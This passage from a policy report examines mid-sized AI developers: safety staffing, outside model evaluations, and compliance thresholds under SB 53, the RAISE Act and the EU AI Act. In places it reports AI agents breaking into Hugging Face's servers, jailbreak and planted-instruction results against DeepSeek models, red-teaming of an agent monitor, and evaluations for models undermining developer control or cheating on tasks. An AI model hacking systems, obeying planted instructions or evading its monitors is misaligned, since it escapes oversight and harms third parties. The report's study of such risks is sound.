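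Mid-sized developers could also give new researchers their first proper job. By one estimate from April 2026, research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, more than three times the number of researchers in the 2025 headcount. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that pay participants or cover their costs, including several for people changing careers. Experienced researchers who can supervise the newcomers are much scarcer, so organisations tend to hire only people who can already work independently.

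Ten mid-sized developers with eight safety staff each would add 80 jobs, increasing the headcount by about 13%. That is a small number of jobs compared with 2,000 graduates a year, and the developers would compete for the same scarce supervisors. Some newcomers create their own jobs instead. According to MATS, a member of its summer 2024 group co-founded Decode Research, which the forum post lists as having two researchers.

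### Staff who disagree with their employer

The number of employers matters most to a researcher who falls out with one of them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

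The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also says they fear communications about the dismissals have discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

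This case shows that a giant lab can dismiss safety researchers over how they handled information while outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified. It doesn't show that a mid-sized developer would have treated the three researchers better, or that they will struggle to find work. The forum post lists dozens of organisations that do related research. A proper test would track everyone who has left a giant lab over safety and compare how many joined mid-sized developers before and after the middle tier thinned in 2024. Nobody appears to have collected that data.

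Competition among the largest developers already gives unhappy staff some choice of employer. Lazzaro (2024) reported that distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic to attract researchers. Moving to a competitor helps less if someone objects to the whole race. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. A mid-sized developer trying to catch up with Anthropic would hardly have met that objection.

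Staff can also speak out without leaving. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. But the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, so signing probably carried much less risk than criticising one's own employer.

New companies may give safety researchers other places to work. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, identifies about five to nine people at Thinking Machines who had held senior posts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It also reports that the largest companies are spending heavily to keep their staff. These figures cover senior people in general, and a new company that recruits a famous engineer may have no safety team.

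There also seems to be no public record of how many safety staff at Inflection, Adept and Character.AI moved to the larger company in each of the 2024 reverse acquihires, or what work they did there. Inflection would be the most interesting case because its trust-and-safety team had real authority, according to the White House scorecard. Checking where the people named on these start-ups' safety publications later worked would provide at least a partial answer.

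### Whether other institutions can do the work

Non-profits, universities and government institutes may already do the research that mid-sized developers would have done. The forum post supports this view, as it lists more researchers in university groups than in the four giant labs combined, and more at the UK AI Security Institute than at any one company. Even if the giant labs have several times more researchers than the post lists, many others work elsewhere.

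Many of these researchers can work without a developer's permission. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest safety subject at the main conferences, with 657 of the 2,328 papers. Researchers can do much of this work on any model whose weights are public. Mid-sized developers that publish strong models therefore help outside researchers even if they employ no safety staff. Losing those models could harm safety research more than losing the developers' own small safety teams.

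Research on unreleased models is harder to replace, because outsiders need the developer's consent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This arrangement could let a non-profit do work that even a well-staffed mid-sized developer could not, since employees of Mistral, for example, have no more right to study an unreleased Claude model than a university professor does.

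Access that depends on a large developer's consent can be narrow or temporary. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski argues that scientists should not have to join one of a few private laboratories to work at the frontier.

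Mid-sized developers can give researchers access to their models during training, along with the training data and records of how customers use the finished product. Researchers can then change how a large model is trained and see whether it behaves more safely. Universities can run similar experiments on smaller models from projects such as EleutherAI, but the results may not hold for larger ones.

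Konwinski proposes a shared research centre with enough computing power to work at the frontier, funded by governments, donors and companies. He accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories. It could replace what a mid-sized developer offers without matching them, but it would need to train large models of its own. Without such a centre, researchers who want to study large models during training must find a place at a company or public project that trains them, and they have fewer to choose from each time a developer like AI21 stops training them.

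## Evaluation records: who gets tested, and by whom

In 2025 and 2026, most of outside evaluators' published work covered models from a few giant developers, and hardly any covered models from mid-sized ones. Losing more mid-sized developers would therefore remove few tests from the public record, but it could make evaluators more dependent on the giants.

### What a serious evaluation takes

A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, which hides what it could do if somebody got past its safeguards. Evaluators therefore also need a version that refuses less, and only the developer can supply one for a closed model. According to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.7 for biological and chemical risks, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes the model refuse. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills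 partly on a version with fewer refusals.

Good tests also need experts. Nine biologists and two chemists probed Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers about 52 laboratory protocols with those of 12 people with PhDs. Once a team has written the questions and collected the human answers, it can reuse them on the next model at little cost. But tests become too easy as models improve. Anthropic reported that the latest models had solved nearly all of its hacking puzzles, so it had to look for new measures.

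Compute costs add up because testers repeat each task many times. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 through each of 15 simulated networks 16 times, for a total of 240 runs. If each run used 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) at a hypothetical price of $10 per million, all 240 runs would cost $240,000.

Evaluators also often run short of time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* describes METR's complaint about its tests of OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini. METR thought more effort would have brought out better performance. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test can't prevent harm that a model does inside the company during development. Apollo gives the break-in at Hugging Face as an example.

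Staff time gives a rough idea of the price. According to METR's list of its work, one employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. At a hypothetical $300,000 per person per year, the METR job would cost about $17,000 and the Apollo one $600,000, before compute and the time of the developer's own staff.

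These costs depend much more on the depth of the test than on the size of the developer, so smaller developers are less able to afford them. A $600,000 evaluation would take about 0.15% of Mistral's yearly revenue, and more than 1% of AI21's when it was earning under $50 million. It would cost three times the budget of a $200,000 volunteer open-weight project.

Evaluators have fixed costs of their own, particularly for security. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that staff give each unreleased model a codename, make a private copy of their testing code, and let only the people working on that evaluation see the model's answers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and in May others probed its systems. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security. An evaluator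 with two clients needs nearly as much protection as one with ten, so new evaluators may struggle to get started.

A cheap standard checklist would help small developers most, but the science isn't developed enough to produce one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. For this kind of risk, at least, evaluation still depends on expensive expert judgement.

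### Outside tests by tier

Governments were early testers of AI models. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

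OpenAI has used the widest range of outside testers. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, it listed five organisations in connection with o3 and said that assessors had received early versions and final release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work, and hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that included pre-release versions.

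The table also includes METR's September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5 and the evidence on biological and cyber risks in the *AI Safety Index*. That evidence comes mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models.

| Tier | Model | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|
| Giant | OpenAI o3 | US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs |
| Giant | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | US and UK government institutes, SecureBio, Irregular |
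| Giant | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo |
| Giant | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Giant | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | METR |
| Giant | Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | Several, mostly unnamed |
| Giant | Meta Muse Spark, xAI Grok 4.1 | Developer's own tests; no outside tester named |
| Giant | Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max | No biological or cyber risk tests mentioned |
| Disputed | DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3 | No biological or cyber risk tests mentioned |
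| Disputed | Zhipu GLM 5 | No details of risk tests |
| Mid-sized | Cohere, AI21 | Not in the index |
| Small project | Marin, BigScience | Not in the index |

Money doesn't guarantee outside testing. Alibaba and xAI could both easily pay for it. Meta is a more complicated case, because it took part in a different kind of assessment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four giant companies, Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each let METR study their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR was looking for risks from AI agents that the companies use themselves.

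The argument about evaluation capacity depends on mid-sized developers contributing a useful share of the testing, and the table gives little support for that. Mistral, DeepSeek and Zhipu make some of the strongest open-weight models, yet none of them gave details of testing whether its latest flagship could help with weapons or cyberattacks. AI21 published its own risk tests, but its models were far from the frontier, where tests matter most.

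However, much testing is never published. China requires some companies to carry out a security assessment before they launch a service, although the index found no binding national rule there on severe risks from frontier models. A bank may test a Mistral model thoroughly before using it and never publish the results. Developers can also pay for private tests, or drop a model after a bad result without publishing a system card.

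These gaps probably make the middle tier look worse than it is, but they are less likely to hide a large programme of outside testing for severe risks. A developer that had paid for such tests would have good reason to say so, especially after a failing grade.

### Evaluators inside the giants

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. It also named as evaluators SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

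The METR team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that it can't veto publication.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence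 it could and couldn't discuss.

Earlier work with less access had fewer problems of this kind. In 2025 METR judged that Anthropic's redactions to a risk report were justified on balance. In the four-company exercise of early 2026, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Closer access may lead to more redaction because evaluators see more that a competitor would want to know.

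Redactions also weaken the idea that mid-sized developers can check the largest developers' safety claims, because Anthropic wants to withhold the redacted information from competitors, including companies like Mistral.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
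- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get any extra access they ask for. It may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce keeps editorial control and will report which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

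*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a further limit on Apollo. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that affects its conclusions.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

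All this work takes up scarce staff. The 2025 headcount of safety researchers listed 31 technical staff at METR, so a team of six would be about a fifth of them, not counting anyone who works on OpenAI. METR may have grown since then, but a mid-sized developer that wanted its help this winter might still have to wait. Demand will rise further if frontier developers meet the White House task force's end-of-December deadline for hiring outside auditors.

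But the giants only take evaluators away from mid-sized developers that want to hire them, and few seem to. For now, the shortage of willing developers probably limits outside testing more than the shortage of staff does. Some of the work done for giants also helps others. Anthropic, Google and xAI have all used the same virology test from SecureBio, for example, and a mid-sized developer that ran it would not have to pay to write its own.

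### Open-weight models after release

Practice is less consistent among developers that publish weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reviewed these developers' policies and found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to release. Meta had published its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral had offered only a system for screening what users type, with no further tests of dangerous capabilities. Meta is much larger than Mistral, so size doesn't explain these gaps.

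A fuller web version, the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, contrasts Anthropic with DeepSeek. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 model with few restrictions, although R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on some combined tests of general ability. Those tests don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but a developer that hasn't tested for such knowledge can't offer much reassurance that its model is safe.

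Governments can fill part of this gap by testing published weights. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they processed.

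CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the American government has an interest in steering buyers away from Chinese models. CAISI's results would be more convincing if an institute in a neutral country reproduced them, which is possible because the models' weights are public.

The timing of these tests is harder to fix. CAISI's report came four months after DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May. A warning at that point could still help a company choose a different model, but if a model might help with a biological attack, testing it after release could be too late.

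### Why a test doesn't cover modified copies

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so earlier test results may no longer hold. Some users remove safeguards on purpose, but Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can also weaken them by accident, and that standard tests often fail to detect this. For example, a hospital could fine-tune a model on medical notes, see it pass the usual tests, and not realise that it had become easier to misuse.

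Testing every copy is impractical. In 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. Spending three person-weeks on each would take more than 11,000 person-years, or about 19 years for all 604 researchers in the 2025 headcount, and people would keep uploading new models in the meantime. Most of these models are too weak to need such a test, but somebody would still have to identify the ones that do.

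A developer can estimate the risk of misuse by modifying its own model before anyone else does. OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the models to be as capable as possible at hacking and dangerous biology, then tested them. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods. If the worst version a skilled team can make is still fairly harmless, most versions made by others should be too. The estimate becomes less reliable as outsiders find better training methods and data.

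Mistral and the Chinese developers could do such testing for the small projects that build on their weights, but the index contains no sign that they have. The loss of a mid-sized developer would matter much more if these companies began to test their models this way.

### Independence, and who the clients are

Some people doubt that the evaluators at the top are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

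The lack of authority is the more serious problem, because better disclosure can't fix it. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had earlier answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the report, and it later gave METR much closer access. This suggests that an evaluator can criticise a giant and keep working with it, at least when the criticism is moderate and the giant wants a reputation for openness.

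With more mid-sized clients, evaluators could rely less on fees from any one giant and so be less vulnerable to pressure, as in the invented example among the formal models. A new evaluator could also gain experience on less sensitive models before asking for access to frontier models. Mid-sized developers could then hire testers as small drug companies hire contract research organisations to run their trials.

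But an evaluator can depend on a developer for access rather than fees. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of compute. It still needs access that only OpenAI can provide, however many mid-sized clients it has. Evaluators may do better by agreeing on common terms, so that a large developer can't choose the least demanding evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for the conditions of such work, and Transluce will use it to report the limits it worked under.

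Evaluators can also lose their independence by being bought. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's current role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Few mid-sized developers could compete with an offer that large.

The evidence so far favours the opposing view, that a few large clients and public money can support enough evaluators, at least for the most capable closed models. METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and Transluce have all found work evaluating these models with no visible demand from the middle tier. Public money is vulnerable, however, to changes in government priorities. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2025 that Singapore's institute concentrated on particular applications and that the American institute's future direction was uncertain.

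Evaluation coverage is much worse for open-weight models, where the Chinese developers and Mistral matter most. Adding more mid-sized developers like these would create more untested models. The new developers would strengthen the evaluation industry only if their customers, investors or governments made them pay for outside tests.

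## Legal thresholds and the cost of compliance by firm size

Governments could make mid-sized developers pay for outside tests, but California and New York have exempted them from most safety duties. The strictest parts of both states' laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Mistral, Cohere and Moonshot all earn less than that, according to the latest figures. The European Union bases its duties on the model instead of the company's revenue, so a mid-sized developer there can have almost as many duties as a very large one.

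### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for state legislators dated 11 September 2025, sets out these developers' duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

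A frontier developer must do much more if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework and follow it. For each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. But the law doesn't specify which tests to run, so a developer that promises little can comply cheaply.

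California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. A smaller frontier developer that skipped its short report would apparently not face these penalties.

Until July 2025, the bill's main duties depended on compute alone. In an earlier *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated 16 July, the same committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It also proposed yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay that would have given the young auditing industry time to grow. By September, after opponents objected, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

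That change matters most to the middle tier. Mistral (about $400 million in annual revenue), Moonshot ($300 million) and Cohere ($200 million) all fall between the old threshold and the new one. If any of them trained a large enough model, the first version would have required a full framework and, from 2030, an outside audit. The final version requires only the short report and the other basic duties. Evaluators therefore lost several possible mid-sized clients before the law passed.

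New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 with amendments, uses the same two thresholds. According to Gluck, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large frontier developers must also register with the state's financial regulator, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the programme's running costs. The act exempts universities doing academic research but contains no whistleblower protections.

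### What the EU asks of model developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation and information duties.

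The act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. It presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model below this threshold in the same category because of its capabilities or number of users.

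A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply, but following it doesn't guarantee that they do. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that such codes grant no presumption of conformity. This contradicts CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, which describes a "presumption of conformity" for developers that follow the Code.

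The Code lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports on each model, according to the text in Zacherl (2025), on *Code of Practice*, an unofficial site run by one of the Code's vice-chairs. They can also ask the EU's AI Office for help in giving outside evaluators access, but they still have to do the tests.

The Code also exempts a developer from its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief could download the better model instead. In December 2026, this meant developers didn't have to protect closed models weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot had lowered its closed competitors' security costs by publishing that model's weights.

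### One developer from each tier

The laws treat Anthropic, Mistral and BigScience very differently. Outsiders can roughly estimate a model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) by the number of tokens it trained on and by six. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

Anthropic is the simple case. Its revenue is far above the $500 million line, and it almost certainly trains above both compute lines.

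Outsiders don't have the figures needed to place Mistral's latest models relative to the legal thresholds. Its older Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters. A model of that size would pass the EU threshold after about 14 trillion training tokens, slightly fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1, and the American threshold after about 136 trillion. Mistral could now afford a training run that passes the American threshold. If a chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs a hypothetical $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, less than a twentieth of what Mistral raised in September 2026. After such a run, only the revenue threshold would exempt Mistral from the full American duties.

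BigScience's BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which took roughly 4 × 10^23 operations. That is far below the American threshold but above the 10^23 operations that the Commission's 2025 guidelines use as a rough sign of a general-purpose model. Volunteers who released a similar model in the EU today would have to meet the basic obligations.

| Law | Anthropic | Mistral | BigScience, releasing BLOOM today |
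|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | All duties | None, unless a model passes 10^26 operations; then basic duties only | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | All duties, registration and fees | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | None |
| AI Act (EU) | All duties for general-purpose models | Basic duties; systemic-risk duties for models above 10^25 operations | Copyright policy and training-data summary; documentation too, unless the licence qualifies as free and open-source |

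Most small projects only fine-tune someone else's model, and they have even fewer obligations. SB 53 counts only the compute that a developer has used or plans to use, so a hobbyist who adapts a huge model doesn't become a frontier developer. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which hardly any volunteer could afford for a leading model.

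The American laws also treat the companies with disputed places in the middle tier as small, because they measure size by revenue. Investors value Moonshot like a giant, but it falls below the $500 million revenue threshold, while a software company with sales of $600 million exceeds it, provided that both train large enough models. A developer can have plenty of investors' money for safety work long before its sales reach $500 million.

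### The small mid-cap category

In July 2026 the EU created a legal category that seems designed for the middle tier. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* defines a small mid-cap as a company with fewer than 750 staff and either annual turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet below a set limit. The category covers companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, which stops at 250 staff. According to the regulation, these companies face similar administrative burdens to smaller ones, and the EU wants to smooth the transition as they grow. The category is an official attempt to address the problem Tybout described, in which rules fall hardest on companies just big enough to be subject to them.

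Nearly all the relief concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Small mid-caps get:

- a simplified form for technical documentation, which the bodies that certify products must accept;
- quality-management duties in proportion to their size;
- priority access to an EU "sandbox", where developers can try out new systems under official supervision;
- lower maximum fines, and attention to their needs when officials write guidance.

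Only small and medium-sized enterprises get a further simplification of quality management. All providers of high-risk systems also get more time, until December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. ACT, a trade group for small developers, had argued that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, and it welcomed the changes in *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026).

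None of this relief changes the duties for general-purpose models, and the main ones, in Articles 51 to 55, remain as they were. Even the sandbox, which is open to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, covers only the finished system and doesn't excuse the provider from its duties for the model. Only the voluntary Code gives small mid-caps special treatment for general-purpose models.

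A small mid-cap with turnover of €100 million faces a higher maximum fine for breaching the general-purpose rules than for most breaches of the high-risk rules. For most high-risk breaches, the limit is now €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, so the company could pay at most €3 million. For general-purpose breaches, Article 101 sets the limit at the higher of the same two figures, so it could pay up to €15 million, which is 15% of its annual turnover. Regulators may well fine it less than the maximum.

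The best-known mid-sized developers are probably too big for the category. Mistral's revenue is more than twice the limit, and its latest funding round alone would put its balance sheet far over. Cohere's revenue is probably over the limit too. AI21 would have qualified for lighter treatment, but it has stopped selling its models as separate products.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in August 2025. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named 21 organisations, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The Commission doesn't sort signatories by size, so the grouping below is approximate.

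| Size | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Very large companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow |
| Mid-sized companies, including Mistral | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, LINAGORA, Mistral, Writer |
| Small companies and projects | AI Studio Delta, Dweve, Open Hippo, Pleias |
| Safety chapter only | xAI |

Mid-sized companies are the largest group, with nine of the 21 full signatories. They seem more willing to sign the Code than they were to make voluntary commitments, probably because the Code helps them meet duties they already have. Business customers may also want to see that they have signed.

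For most of these nine, though, signing is weak evidence of how they handle severe risks. Experts drafted the safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would owe the systemic-risk duties. A company that makes image generators or modest language models can sign all three chapters and in practice follow only the ones on transparency and copyright.

Mistral, one of the signatories, had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The Code commits it to write a framework for any model with systemic risk and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral may therefore have given regulators a framework without publishing it, in which case the scorecards would understate what it does.

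Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are not on the list of signatories. They have the same legal duties as signatories if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show compliance in some other way. These companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models, so the Code applies least to the models that users can most easily modify.

### What compliance costs firms of different sizes

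Three well-known studies measure how regulation affects firms of different sizes or how firms respond to it, but none of them covers AI developers.

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated how much of their wage bills firms across the American economy spent on following government rules. They used official data on jobs at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2014 and descriptions of each occupation's tasks. The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how strictly the researchers defined compliance work. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell.

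Mid-sized firms bear the highest relative cost on this measure, and a mid-sized AI developer could easily have 500 employees. A likely explanation is that many rules exempt the smallest firms, while the largest can spread a compliance department over more staff. But the study measured spending on labour, and didn't show that mid-sized firms shrank, closed or sold up because of these costs.

The cost of compliance also looks small beside an AI developer's other expenses. Suppose a developer has 500 staff who earn an average of $300,000, for a wage bill of $150 million. If it spent 3.3% of that on compliance, the cost would be about $5 million, or just over 1% of a revenue of $400 million. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions. AI rules might cost more than the average American regulation because severe-risk tests need scarce experts, but they would have to cost many times more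 to matter as much as the cost of chips.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, took effect in May 2018. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that consumers' gains from apps would be about a third lower in the long run.

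The fall in new apps is the more worrying result for AI, because products that were never made don't appear in lists of closures and takeovers. But the study counted apps, which are much cheaper to launch or abandon than language models, and it didn't compare small, mid-sized and large developers. If AI followed the same pattern, volunteer projects on tiny budgets would probably give up before a company like Mistral. The study also relies largely on comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes at the time, such as Google's own app rules, may explain some of the exits.

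In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must then, for example, set up a works council and follow stricter rules on mass redundancies. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees and unusually few with just over. This suggests that some owners deliberately kept their firms small.

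"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labour rules that start at 50 employees cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. The total loss was 3.4% of national income if wages adjusted as slowly as they usually do in France, and 0.7% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, while small firms gained because they avoided the rules and paid lower wages. The study is direct evidence that a threshold can reduce the number of firms just above it, although 50 employees is at the very bottom of the size range for a mid-sized AI developer.

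The faster an AI developer is growing, the less reason it has to stay below a threshold. Suppose a developer keeps 10% of its revenue as profit and must spend $5 million a year on full compliance once revenue reaches $500 million. Its profit drops from $50 million to $45 million when it crosses the threshold, and it needs $550 million in revenue to earn $50 million again. If revenue doubles every year, that takes about seven weeks, so hardly any developer would hold back growth to avoid the cost. At 5% growth a year, it takes about two years. French-style clustering below the threshold is therefore more likely if the AI market matures and growth slows.

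Limiting compute is easier than limiting revenue. A developer can stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations without turning away customers, then improve the model by letting it use more compute when it answers questions. A compute threshold might therefore affect which models companies train before a revenue threshold affects how large they grow.

### Rules that thin the middle, and exemptions that leave gaps

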